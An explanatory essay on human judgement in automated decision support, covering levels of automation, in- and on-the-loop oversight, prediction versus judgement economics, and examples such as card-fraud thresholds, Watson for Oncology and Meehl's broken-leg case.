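# Human-in-the-loop decision support: does automation change human judgement or remove it?

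## Decision support and the stages of a decision

A decision support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. A loan officer who reads a risk score before signing uses one, as does a shop manager who consults a list of suggested prices. An automated decision takes effect without a person having to act on the individual case, as when an airline's website changes a fare. Much business software falls between these two types, and researchers disagree about what has happened to the human judgement that used to go into such decisions. Some think it has moved to another point in the process, some that it must stay where it was, some that it should give way to better models, and some that it has already gone and people now only sign off on the result.

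### From programmed decisions to decision support

In 1960 the American social scientist Herbert Simon distinguished programmed from nonprogrammed decisions. A decision is programmed to the extent that it recurs and somebody has worked out a definite procedure for it. It is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is new, hard to pin down, or important enough to need its own treatment. Simon meant these as the two ends of a continuum. He also divided problem solving into three phases: intelligence (in the military sense, looking for conditions that call for a decision), design (inventing and analysing possible courses of action) and choice (selecting one). Any phase can contain smaller decisions with the same three phases.

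Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, adopted both ideas but replaced Simon's terms with "structured" and "unstructured", because they thought his terms emphasised the computer too much and the character of the problem too little. A problem is fully structured when people can write rules for all three phases. In their example of stock control with steady demand and known costs, a formula gives the quantity to reorder when stock falls below a set point, and the order follows automatically. A decision is semi-structured when people cannot write such rules for one or two of the phases.

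How structured a decision is has little to do with the level of management it belongs to. An oil company's mix of large tankers, small tankers and pipelines is a strategic matter, but Gorry and Scott Morton counted it as structured because economic factors largely determine the answer and a simulation can find it. Scheduling jobs on the machines in a workshop is everyday work, but they counted it as unstructured because nobody then had a good model of it. They complained that after fifteen years of computers in industry, almost all the effort had gone into structured, routine operations, and few systems had changed how managers made decisions. They didn't think more data would help much, because they believed most managers already had enough information but lacked good ways of working with it.

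For semi-structured decisions, they proposed dividing the decision by phase. If finding the problem is hard but solving it is easy, a manager and a computer can look for the problem together, and the computer can then solve it. They called software for the less structured decisions "management decision systems". The name "decision support system" spread during the 1970s, and histories of the field disagree about its origin. Averweg, in *Historical Overview of Decision Support Systems (DSS)*, credits the British academic P. G. W. Keen, while others credit Gorry and Scott Morton. Keen and Scott Morton's 1978 book reserved the term for decisions where computers can help but, in a phrase Averweg reports, "the manager's judgment is essential".

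That is a stipulation and doesn't show that any particular decision needs a manager. If a formula takes over the decision, the software no longer counts as decision support. Gorry and Scott Morton expected this to happen all the time. They wrote that the line between structured and unstructured decisions moves, and that building support systems moves it faster because the work makes people spell out their decision rules. Reordering stock was once the job of a well-paid middle manager whose skill visibly affected profits. By 1971 a formula did better than most people, on average and for standard items. They denied that managers would run out of work, arguing that every solved problem leaves ten others waiting. They may be right, but they gave no evidence for this, and even an endless supply of problems would not guarantee that the manager who used to reorder the stock would be the one to get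 them.

### Four stages and ten levels

Engineers who studied pilots and plant operators arrived at stages similar to Simon's. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an option and carrying it out. Simon's list ended with the choice, so the last stage is an addition, but the model has no separate stage for inventing options. That omission matters less for a card payment, where the options are already set (approve, refuse or ask), than for a merger.

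Each stage can have its own degree of automation. The idea of degrees goes back to 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. They did not intend the scale as guidance for designers, though critics later complained that it gave none. The 2000 version of the scale is as follows.

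| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
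| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Acts alone and leaves the person no part |

The wording of the levels fits choosing and acting better than gathering and analysing, where there is nothing to veto. Still, combining levels with stages allows a much finer description than "automated" does. A system can be at level 10 for gathering information and at level 4 for choosing what to do about it. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that the choice of level matters because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They treat this as a premise of their model. It is an open question whether the premise holds for business decisions and whether the changed activity still counts as judgement.

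### One card payment, handled twice

In a hypothetical case, a bank that screens card payments for fraud checks a £600 payment made late in the evening at an electronics shop in Lisbon, on a card whose owner lives in Leeds.

Suppose first that people do all the work. The shop telephones the bank, where a clerk gathers information by pulling the customer's file, noting the amount and the place, and asking the shopkeeper what the customer is buying. Then she analyses it. The customer has never spent this much on electronics but paid an airline last week, so a holiday is plausible. She thinks fraud is unlikely, though not very unlikely. Next she decides whether to approve the payment, refuse it, or hold it while she rings the customer. Finally she carries out her decision by reading an authorisation code to the shopkeeper or telling him no.

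Software can handle the first three stages. It collects the payment's amount, time and place, the type of shop and the card's history. It turns these into a score that estimates the probability of fraud. It then compares the score with a threshold and proposes a block. An analyst sees the payment and the proposal on her screen and presses the button that carries out the block.

On paper, the reviewer has only the last stage left, but she may do more before she presses the button. If she opens the file, spots the airline payment and rings the customer, she does some gathering, analysing and choosing of her own. She may also just press the button and take the next case. The diagram of the system is the same either way, so knowing which stages the software covers is not enough to tell how much a person contributes. Someone also chose the threshold earlier, based on what the bank thinks a wrong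 block costs compared with a missed fraud.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the analyst's position as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use these terms loosely. The same phrase covers a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation and a worker who labels examples from which a model learns. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose dropping the loop metaphor and looking at causes instead. Their definitions depend on whether a decision is still made if the person does nothing.

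A person is in the loop if the system cannot issue a decision unless she acts. She is on the loop if the system can issue a decision without her but she can prevent or change it, and Baum and Laux compare her in this role to a switch. The boundary falls between levels 5 and 6 of the scale, because at level 5 the system waits for her to approve its suggestion, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless she vetoes the suggestion within a short time. The debate on autonomous weapons supplies a third term, "out of the loop", for systems that act with no human involvement. In decision support, a person is out of the loop when she cannot stop or change the decision.

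In the Lisbon example, the analyst is in the loop if the system holds the payment until she presses a button. She is on the loop if the system blocks the payment after thirty seconds unless she objects. She is out of the loop for that payment if the block takes effect within a fraction of a second and she learns of it the next morning.

A bank can easily be wrong about which of these arrangements it has. The buyer is waiting at a till, so the system needs a rule for what happens when the analyst is away. If it refuses unanswered cases by default, she is required for approvals but not for refusals. The bank may still describe her as a required approver, so it helps to check the default as well as the organisation chart.

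Whether there is a human in the loop also depends on which decision is meant and where it is taken to begin and end. Baum and Laux count a person as on the loop if they read the logs every week and adjust the system, or if they set limits in advance and can revise them later. Such a person cannot correct tonight's payment but can change how next month's is handled. One person may also hold several positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver has to confirm each lane change, can override the route, and can influence emergency braking only by setting its sensitivity beforehand.

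The causal question leaves out the quality of anyone's thinking. A required click counts as a gate however little thought goes into it, so the test cannot separate a working check from nominal oversight, meaning approval that is on record but has little or no effect on outcomes. Baum and Laux accept this and add a distinction about how the person forms her view. A judge who reads a risk score can reason about the case separately and then weigh the score, whereas a surgeon whose display marks tissue boundaries cannot form the same judgement without the display. Some cases fall between these. A clinician who has worked for years beside a warning system may have learned to see danger in the system's terms, even when she overrules it, which would weaken her as an independent check. Baum and Laux make this point conceptually, without measurements, but an analyst who has looked at fraud scores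 throughout her career could well be in the clinician's position.

### Two senses of judgement

"Judgement" covers two activities, deciding what outcomes are worth and assessing what a particular case calls for. Much of the disagreement about automation comes from confusing them. Simon drew a similar distinction in a passage quoted at the head of *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024). He said that reasoning about action needs two kinds of input, "should's" (the values to be achieved) and "is's" (the facts about the world).

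For the bank, the first activity is settling how bad it is to leave an honest customer embarrassed at a till, compared with losing £600 to a thief. The second is working out whether this buyer is the cardholder on holiday. They behave differently under automation. The bank can settle the first once, for millions of payments, through someone who never looks at a single one. The second comes up again with every payment, and past cases with known outcomes give a model something to learn from. No list of past frauds contains the worth of a customer's embarrassment. (A model that learns from analysts' past decisions, as opposed to actual frauds, will pick up whatever weights those analysts were using, and it may be that nobody at the bank ever chose them.)

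Gorry and Scott Morton wrote that unstructured problems need a manager's judgement, but they did not separate two reasons for this, unclear goals and unfamiliar circumstances. A rule or a model can take over the assessment of cases without making the goals any clearer. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a decision still involves judgement and both be right, if one is thinking of assessing cases and the other of deciding what the goals are.

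### What cognitive computing was meant to add

In the 2010s IBM promoted the label "cognitive computing" for systems that interpret unstructured data, such as documents, speech and images, and offer people ranked hypotheses. Older decision support mostly used figures from databases and models built by an analyst with the manager. The newer systems were meant to process unstructured material directly, learn from use and offer advice unprompted. At the bank, such a system might find the customer's message about a trip to Portugal and rank "cardholder travelling" above "stolen card". Most of the gain would be in gathering and analysing information.

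In a company blog post, IBM says the technology should augment human cognition. It lists common sense, value judgements and self-direction as human strengths, and large-scale mathematics and pattern recognition as machine strengths. The list includes both senses of judgement, common sense for assessing the case and value judgements for assessing the worth of outcomes. But this is the division of labour a vendor hoped for, and the post doesn't explain what would keep people doing their share once the machine's hypotheses become good.

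Cognitive computing has no agreed definition in research or in industry. A group of software firms and academics tried to write one, and KMWorld's *Cognitive computing* reports that they identified two types of system. Some deliver information suited to what a person needs at that moment, and others find patterns and surprises. Neither description specifies who chooses or who acts. The new name may have appealed partly because it avoided the term "artificial intelligence". CRA's *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, a profile of IBM Research for the Computing Research Association, says that Hollywood and the media had distorted the public's picture of artificial intelligence. As far as human judgement is concerned, a "cognitive" system is a decision support system that is better at reading, unless somebody lets its output take effect without a person's involvement.

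### The question

The same hope appears in more recent work, without the label. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that people's contribution has to shift towards specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing systems. They find support for the shift in experiments but, so far, barely any sign of it in data on actual jobs. Even if later jobs data show the shift, "people" is a vague word here, because the effects may differ from person to person. When the bank's software takes over the assessment of payments, the head of the fraud department may gain a say over the threshold while the analyst loses her reason to open the file. The software supplier may have set some of the weights without telling either of them, and the cardholder in Lisbon is affected by the decision but has no part in making it. The question is therefore at which stages of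 a decision, in which of the two senses, and for whom judgement remains.

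## The view that judgement moves to another stage

On one view, software takes over some stages of a decision and people's judgement moves to the others. The idea predates the term "decision support". In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners. In a passage that Deloitte's *Cognitive collaboration* quotes, he wrote that "Men will set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria" and evaluate the results, while computers will do the routine work that prepares for a decision. Keen and Scott Morton belonged to the same tradition when they reserved decision support for problems that need a manager's judgement.

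John Kelly, IBM's senior vice president in charge of research, gave the company's version of this view in the profile that CRA published. He denied that offering hypotheses and recommendations gave cognitive systems any autonomy. Banks were already using IBM's Watson system to analyse customers' requests and financial data before making investment recommendations, and companies in heavily regulated industries were querying it about changes in the law. Kelly expected human work to become more interesting and more valuable as a result, arguing that people had always found higher-value skills after earlier technologies. His argument has some historical support, but it doesn't explain why judgement in particular should gain.

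Three economists at the University of Toronto, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, argue that artificial intelligence makes human judgement more valuable by making prediction cheaper. When one ingredient of a decision becomes cheaper, they reason, people use more of it, and the ingredients used with it become more valuable. People will "specialize in weighing the costs and benefits of different decisions", they wrote in an article quoted in *AI advances to put greater value on human judgment* (2017). Agrawal made the same case in an interview eight years later, maintaining that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*).

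### Prediction and judgement in the economists' model

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb define prediction as using known information to generate new information. In their model, a person chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world, θ, and receives a payoff u(x, θ) that depends on both. A prediction narrows down θ. Somebody also has to work out u, meaning what each action would be worth to the person in each state. This thinking takes time, and Agrawal and colleagues call it "judgement". Textbook decision theory instead assumes that the person already knows u.

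This is close to the first of the two senses of judgement, deciding what outcomes are worth. They count much of the second, assessing a particular case, as prediction. Their claim that judgement will become more valuable therefore does not extend to the skill of a bank analyst who tells holidaymakers from thieves.

In a small example of the model, a shop manager can keep her present supplier, which is worth 10 to her, or switch to a new one, which will be worth 15 or 0. The result depends on whether demand next year is high or low, which are equally likely. She hasn't yet thought through what switching would mean in either kind of year, so for each she gives 15 and 0 even chances. The table shows what she can expect on average, leaving aside the cost of her time.

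| | She does not think it through | She thinks it through |
|---|---|---|
| No demand forecast | 10 | 11.25 |
| Perfect demand forecast | 10 | 12.5 |

If she neither thinks the decision through nor has a forecast, switching is worth 7.5 on average, so she stays with her current supplier and gets 10. A perfect forecast alone changes nothing, because she learns that demand will be high but not whether the new supplier is better when demand is high. If she thinks it through but has no forecast, she switches only if she finds that switching is better in both kinds of year, which has a one in four chance. With both, she switches whenever it is better in the coming year, which happens half the time, and she gets 1.25 more on average than she would by thinking it through without a forecast.

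Agrawal and colleagues conclude that, in general, prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement isn't too difficult. Their proof shows that there is also a limit when judgement is very easy. A forecast also saves the manager effort, because she need only think about the kind of year that is coming. If she is quick enough to look into both kinds anyway, becoming even quicker makes the forecast less useful to her, because it saves her less effort. Even in the model, then, prediction raises the value of judgement only within a range. They also assume that only people can judge, on the ground that no machine in 2019 could work out what people value. Systems may now be able to guess a manager's preferences, but guessing them well doesn't give a system the authority to set them.

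### One threshold for millions of payments

The economists use card fraud as an example. A bank that knows whether a payment is fraudulent knows whether to approve it, but a bank that is unsure needs to know how bad it would be to refuse an honest payment or approve a fraudulent one. The chapter doesn't give a rule for this decision, but one can be derived in a few lines.

Let p be the probability that the payment is fraudulent, c the cost of blocking a good payment, and L the loss from letting a fraud through. Blocking is a mistake only if the payment is good, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c. Approving is a mistake only if the payment is fraudulent, so its expected cost is pL. The bank should block when

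pL > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to p > c/(c + L).

If c is £5 and L is £100, the threshold is 5/105, or 4.8%. If c is £20, it is 20/120, or 16.7%. The bank would block a payment with a 10% chance of fraud in the first case and approve it in the second, on the same evidence. The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. For the £600 payment in Lisbon, if the bank would bear the whole loss, the threshold is 0.8% with c at £5 and 3.2% with c at £20.

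The software can work out p, but someone at the bank has to decide the value of c. Suppose the bank handles ten million payments a month, each of about £100, and one in 500 of them scores between 4.8% and 16.7%. Raising c from £5 to £20 then changes the outcome of 20,000 payments a month. The relocation view is most convincing here, because a human judgement made only once governs all of those payments.

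The rule assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about one in ten of the payments scored at 10% are frauds. It also assumes that a wrongly blocked payment harms every customer equally, though a traveller with no other card suffers more than someone with three. The bank can set a different c for each group of customers, but then it has more judgements to make.

### Where judgement goes

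Thresholds are one destination among several. The table lists seven, with an invented but ordinary business case for each.

| Destination | What someone has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What the system should aim for | A lender chooses between the fewest defaults and the highest profit |
| Data and labels | Which past cases the system learns from, and how to classify them | A bank decides whether a disputed payment was fraud or a purchase the customer forgot |
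| Thresholds and limits | How much risk to accept and how far the system may go | A retailer forbids its pricing software to sell below cost |
| Routing | Which cases a person should see | An insurer lets software accept ordinary car policies and refers building firms to an underwriter |
| Exceptions | What to do with a case the system has passed on | The underwriter prices cover for a type of business the insurer has never covered |
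| Monitoring | Whether the system still works | A fraud team notices that thieves have changed their methods |
| Answering for the result | Who explains a decision and puts it right | A complaints manager compensates a traveller after a wrong block |

Choosing an objective for a predictive model is harder than it looks. *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) shows that maximising accuracy is generally not the best aim when people will combine the model's output with their own checks. For instance, if a bank's analysts are already good at recognising holidaymakers, the bank may gain more from a model that is good at detecting the frauds they miss than from the most accurate one.

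The card rule allowed only blocking and approving, but the bank can also call the customer. Suppose a call costs £2 and always settles whether the payment is fraudulent. With c at £5 and L at £100, calling is cheaper than approving when p is above 2%, and cheaper than blocking when p is below 60%. Every payment between those figures should go to a person, and the old threshold of 4.8% no longer applies. The amount of work left for the analysts then depends largely on the cost of a call.

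It is less clear which exceptions people will get. Deloitte expects them to get the difficult ones, and gives commercial insurance as an example. There are fewer businesses than cars or homes, and a pickle maker has little in common with a construction company, so a model has few comparable cases to learn from. It also can't determine whether the information it receives is accurate or complete. Software can therefore underwrite small, straightforward risks and leave underwriters more time for complicated ones.

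Agrawal and colleagues think the most difficult cases may go to machines too. They imagine ranking situations from the most to the least frequent. For the most common, people already know the best action and can program it. For the rarest, nobody knows how to do better than some safe default, which a machine can apply as well as a person. People are left with the situations in between, which are common enough for a system to recognise but too rare for anyone to have written a rule. The economists offer this as speculation, and their model leaves out the gathering of new facts. In the model a person can only think harder about payoffs, whereas an underwriter facing an unfamiliar business can visit the premises and ask questions. Where new facts are easy to get, Deloitte's expectation seems better.

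The boundary between human and automated decisions shifts over time. When people handle the middle cases, their employer can study their decisions and automate those too. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the effect of cheap prediction on jobs as ambiguous, since it sometimes improves a human decision and sometimes automates it.

### The people who had the judgement before

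The people who exercise judgement at these seven destinations needn't be the people who exercised it before. If a bank uses software to make the assessments that three hundred analysts used to make, a committee of five may set the threshold. Judgement has then moved within the bank, but most of the analysts no longer exercise it. Deloitte, which argues for collaboration between people and machines, accepts that credit scoring largely eliminated the job of bank loan officer.

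The economists' theory does not imply that the person who used to predict will become the person who judges. Agrawal and colleagues discuss a scan on which software gives a mass in the liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Somebody still has to decide how valuable a biopsy would be in each case. They ask whether this person should be the radiologist, someone involved later in the patient's treatment, or a new kind of specialist who combines radiology with pathology, and they leave the question open.

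Kelly would reply that people adapt and find new skills. That may be true of a workforce over a generation, but it doesn't much help a fifty-year-old analyst. A better reply comes from the 2019 model. As prediction improves, a person knows enough for careful thought to be worthwhile in more situations, so a task absorbs more human labour, other things being equal. But the employer also has the opportunity to program what those people do, which could offset this effect. Where the work survives, its terms may still change. An employer can't write into a contract what good judgement would require in each situation, and the economists speculate that firms will rely more on subjective assessments of performance.

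Defenders of the committee can also point to the quality of its decisions. Three hundred analysts each have a private value of c, so what happens to a customer depends on who is on shift, whereas people can argue about a single written figure and change it. On the other hand, the analysts' errors partly cancel out, while an error in the single figure affects every customer in the same direction. These points concern how the bank decides, and the complaint was about who gets to decide. That complaint seems to me correct for the caseworkers, and defenders of the view would do better to concede it. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) come close to conceding it in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*. They compare artificial intelligence to an island of millions of tireless geniuses who work for modest wages, and think that whether the result is prosperity or instability depends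 at least partly on choices that people have yet to make.

### What a ranked list has already chosen

The view also assumes that software can stop at analysis and leave the choice to a person. Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals to help doctors choose cancer treatments, is a good test of this. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela) says that the software extracted details such as age, stage of cancer and test results from the patient's record, and the doctor checked them and added anything missing. The software then drew on more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks, and on training by oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The doctor received a list of treatments marked green for recommended, amber for worth considering or red for not recommended, with links to the literature.

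The system is nominally decision support, since the doctor and patient choose, but Di Nucci and colleagues point out that it supports their choice partly by making one of its own. They describe a continuum from giving the system very little influence to giving it full control. A doctor could treat its list as one opinion among several or simply choose the top option.

The ranking also reflected a value judgement. Watson ordered treatments by the chance of "disease-free survival", but a patient near the end of life may prefer a few comfortable months to a slightly better chance of a cure. Doctors and patients have long disagreed about such trade-offs, and by choosing one measure, IBM made one position the default. Di Nucci and colleagues suspect that such measures are chosen because a computer can calculate them easily, which is a poor reason to prefer them.

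Watson's training raises a similar problem, because doctors at Sloan Kettering in New York supplied its preferred answers. Early tests measured how often Watson's recommendations matched local specialists' choices, counting a match if the specialists' choice appeared anywhere in the green or amber groups. An IBM-funded study in India found 96.4% agreement for lung cancer and 81% for colon cancer. A study in Thailand found 83% overall, and South Korean studies found about 40%. High agreement can show that a system is roughly as good as the specialists, which may be a reason to use it to save their time. It can't show that the system is better, because a better system would sometimes disagree. The tests also partly measured how far doctors in other countries shared the opinions of the New York doctors. Some of the disagreement in Thailand arose because local oncologists preferred guidelines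 from outside the United States, especially for stomach cancer.

Defenders of the relocation view can reply that the doctor still made the final decision. She could choose an amber treatment, read the evidence and ask the hospital to adapt the system to local guidelines and available drugs. They can add that the criterion could become a setting, so that doctor and patient choose what to rank by before they see any ranking. This is a good reply for future designs, but it requires the doctor to know that the list has a criterion. IBM had said that people would supply the values. As sold, Watson seems to have moved judgement as the view predicts, but some of it moved out of the hospital to people at IBM.

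Responsibility didn't move as clearly as judgement did. Di Nucci and colleagues argue that a doctor who defends a treatment by saying that Watson recommended it refers the patient to an authority the patient can neither see nor challenge. If she says the recommendation is her own, the patient can at least ask her why. They conclude that hospitals should delegate at most the support of such decisions to a system like this, not the decisions themselves.

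### Judgement made long before the outcome

A harder objection is that judgement exercised early enough may no longer count as judgement about the outcome. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, develops this objection for military AI agents, meaning systems built around a language model that plan and carry out their own steps towards a goal, but little in her reasoning depends on weapons. She proposes as a minimum standard that human judgement must form part of the explanation of why the outcome occurred. She means explanation in the ordinary sense, as whatever we would point to first if asked why things turned out as they did.

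Davidovic considers ways in which human judgement might still meet the standard. People exercise judgement when they design and test the system, but an agent breaks its instructions into sub-goals and revises these based on what it has stored, until neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's explain the result. People could also supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic grants that real supervision would satisfy some critics, but she doubts that people could keep up with the agent's speed and volume without another AI tool in between, which would do some interpreting of its own.

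Finally, a person can approve the result. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who receives a selective file from a police officer. The officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that supports his alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers, but she charges an innocent man because of what the officer left out.

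The card threshold passes this test. If a customer asks why the bank blocked her £100 payment, the bank can answer that the payment had a 10% chance of being fraudulent and that, valuing her inconvenience at £5, it blocks anything above 4.8%. That explanation includes the committee's judgement, even if the committee met long ago. But if an agent decides which records to fetch and doesn't fetch the airline payment, the analyst who approves the block is in the prosecutor's position, and the value of c explains very little. Davidovic mentions fraud detection at banks as a civilian example of combining data in this way, though she doesn't claim that it fails her standard.

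I think the main reply to her test is that it gives different answers to different questions. The committee's choice of c largely explains why the bank blocks thousands of honest travellers every month, but a missing record may explain why it blocked a particular one. People can judge what outcomes are worth fairly well from a distance, since they can do so for a whole class of cases, but nobody can assess a particular case before it exists. Davidovic suggests that the permissible distance should depend on why we wanted human judgement, whether for safety, responsibility, dignity or the stability of institutions. A shopper mostly wants the right payments to go through and may not care who thought about hers, while someone who has lost a job may care a great deal about who considered their case.

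### Judgement that loses value

Even where judgement stays close to the individual case, cheaper prediction can make some of it worthless, as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) themselves found in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. They use "judgement" more broadly here, to mean the ability to notice relevant facts that nobody could describe in advance.

For example, a buyer for a chain of shops might choose between a standard range, worth 10, and a fashionable one, worth 14 if a trend is real and 0 if it isn't. If both outcomes are equally likely, the fashionable range is worth 7 on average, so without a forecast she orders the standard one. She may notice a hidden opportunity that adds 8 to the fashionable range's value if the trend is real. This raises its average value to 11, so she orders it instead. Noticing a hidden cost of the fashionable range wouldn't change her order,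 because she already planned to order the standard one.

If she then gets a reliable forecast that the trend is real, she orders the fashionable range by default, and spotting the opportunity no longer affects her decision. Spotting a hidden cost of 8 does, because the cost reduces the range's value from 14 to 6 and she returns to the standard range. Better prediction has replaced her skill at spotting opportunities and made her skill at spotting problems more valuable. Agrawal and colleagues find that, for someone equally good at both, prediction raises the value of judgement only if the possible loss from the risky choice is more than twice the possible gain, compared with the safe choice.

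Judgement about the threshold for card payments may also become less important. As fraud scores improve, more of them approach 0 or 100%, where any positive values of c and L lead to the same decision. The committee's judgement about c matters only for payments with scores between those extremes. By contrast, even a perfect forecast left the shop manager unsure which supplier to choose. Whether better prediction makes judgement more valuable seems to depend on whether people already know what they would do once they had the facts. If they do, better prediction gradually leaves them with nothing to judge.

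In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) find that tools for thinking always complement "opportunity judgment", by which they now mean recognising a chance to start or improve a process, not the buyer's ability to spot a hidden gain. The tools don't necessarily complement "payoff judgment", or knowing which action to take in a given state, although the economists based their 2019 argument on it.

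Attention is also limited, so in the 2018 paper Agrawal and colleagues assume that a person's judgement gets worse as she watches more kinds of decision. Her best policy is to watch those where hidden facts matter most and let the machine's prediction settle the rest, including some where her involvement would have improved the result. She keeps formal authority over all the decisions, but the machine has what the economists call real authority over those she ignores. If the decisions that most need her become more common, she does best to watch even fewer kinds.

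Each time she steps in because of a hidden cost, she also gives the machine another example to learn from, and with enough examples it can predict the cost without her. The economists see limits to this. Some events, such as presidential elections, are too rare to supply enough examples, and some people will refuse to hand over the data. Employees may also sabotage the training if they think its purpose is to replace them.

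## The view that people must stay because systems miss context

According to the relocation view, people need not judge each case, provided that they exercise judgement elsewhere. Many managers and professionals believe instead that somebody has to look at each case, because the software will miss something about it. They have three arguments, which they often don't separate. The informational argument is that relevant facts lie outside the system's data. The argument from change is that the world stops resembling the past on which the system was based. The normative argument is that organisations owe people consideration as individuals, however much information their software has. The three arguments support different arrangements, and better software could weaken some of the three much more than others.

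### The broken leg

The best-known example of the informational argument comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared experts' predictions about people with those of simple formulas and mostly favoured the formulas. In the example, as retold by Recht (2025) in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, a table of past frequencies gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday. Anyone who knows that he has a broken leg this Friday will lower the estimate to nearly zero.

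The broken-leg example is persuasive partly because it is so clear. A broken leg is too rare for the table to include, but its effect is close to certain, and anyone can see that effect and check that the leg is broken. Most of what professionals know about a case is less clear. An interviewer who felt that a job applicant was evasive may have noticed something important or may have misread a nervous person.

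Meehl accepted that experts can notice such exceptions, but he insisted on counting how often their guesses came true, as one would for a formula. In 1989, he and fellow psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned in *Science* that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones.

This can happen even to a careful expert. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right. Ten of its 100 mistakes are real broken legs, and the expert catches them all. She also sees a broken leg in one in thirty of the other 990 cases, which makes 33 false alarms. The formula was right in about 30 of these and wrong in three. By overriding it each time, she corrects 13 predictions and spoils 30, so the number of correct predictions falls from 900 to 883. Her overrides would reduce accuracy if she raised more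 than about twelve false alarms in the 990 cases.

This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. Recht's main point about Meehl's contests is that the scoring rule, chosen beforehand, largely determines who wins. If missing a real broken leg is three times as bad as any other mistake, the same expert is worth having, because her corrections count for 33 and the damage she does counts for 30. Whether she helps therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and deciding that requires a judgement about the value of outcomes, not about any individual case.

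### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Some relevant knowledge is missing from the data because the person who has it can't express it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a face without being able to say how. A lender who has visited hundreds of workshops may likewise sense that one is badly run without being able to list the signs, so she can't enter them in a form.

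Meehl and his colleague William Grove replied by distinguishing the kind of information from the way of combining it. A formula can include a skilled clinician's rating, or a nurse's note that a patient was "withdrawn". A 1941 scale for predicting how patients would respond to electroshock therapy even used psychiatrists' opinions on whether a patient had an anal or an oral character. The lender could therefore score each workshop from one to five, with no explanation, and let the formula combine her score with the accounts. She would still gather information but would no longer make the decision. This works only if somebody has thought to ask for the score, so it doesn't cover things nobody anticipated, such as a broken leg.

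Tacit skills have also become easier to automate. Given enough recorded examples of people using a skill, software can learn it without anyone writing down the rule. It now recognises faces, which was Polanyi's own example of a tacit skill. Recht notes that as late as 1986, Meehl described the machine reading of printed characters as barely functional.

### Four premises

In a hypothetical case, a food wholesaler's software recommends stopping a restaurant's credit because the restaurant has paid late for two months. The account manager knows that a gas company dug up the street outside, which kept customers away, and that the street reopened last week, so she keeps the credit open. Under the informational argument, decisions like this one justify keeping her in the loop only if four premises hold.

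| Premise | In the example | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts exist outside the data | The roadworks explain the late payments | She only combines the same figures in another way |
| People notice them | She visits the restaurant | The company pays for a check that adds nothing |
| People weigh them rightly | She can tell how much of the lateness the roadworks explain | Her overrides may make decisions worse |
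| Keeping her costs less than giving the system the facts | She visits anyway, to take orders | The company should collect the facts and automate the decision |

If there are no outside facts, the question is whether she or a formula combines the same evidence better, which is what Meehl studied.

Whether people notice relevant facts that the system lacks depends on where they work. The account manager has seen the trench, but a reviewer at head office who has only the software's data is unlikely to know about it. A company that assigns the review to someone far from the case may satisfy its own policy without gaining any information. The people who know the most of these facts are often junior staff with no authority to override the system.

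If she notices the roadworks but exaggerates their effect, the company can still use her observation by having her report the roadworks and letting a model weigh them, as with the workshop scores. Finding out how well people weigh such facts in practice requires experiments and company records, because one vivid example can't settle the question either way.

Either people or formulas can be cheaper. Meehl estimated that deciding about a patient in a case conference at the US Veterans Administration cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under a psychologist's supervision. But Grove and Meehl found a case where people were cheaper. An automated interpretation of a common personality test cost about $30 in the 1990s. Most clinicians they observed took 10 to 40 minutes to do the same work, which at $30 an hour comes to $5 to $20. A wholesaler with a few hundred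 customers may find an account manager cheaper than data on roadworks, but one with a hundred thousand customers might reasonably buy the data.

### What language models can now read

The newest objection to the informational argument is that language models can use much of the context that previously only people could use. Grove and Meehl partly anticipated this. They suggested that clinics could tape-record case conferences and build a formula from the facts clinicians mentioned. They also thought it would be foolish to dismiss the "science fiction idea" of a computer that analyses a patient's words during a session. Recht observes that language models can now process detailed health records, and that the range of machine-readable material is growing every day. At the wholesaler, a model might find a mention of the roadworks in an email from the account manager.

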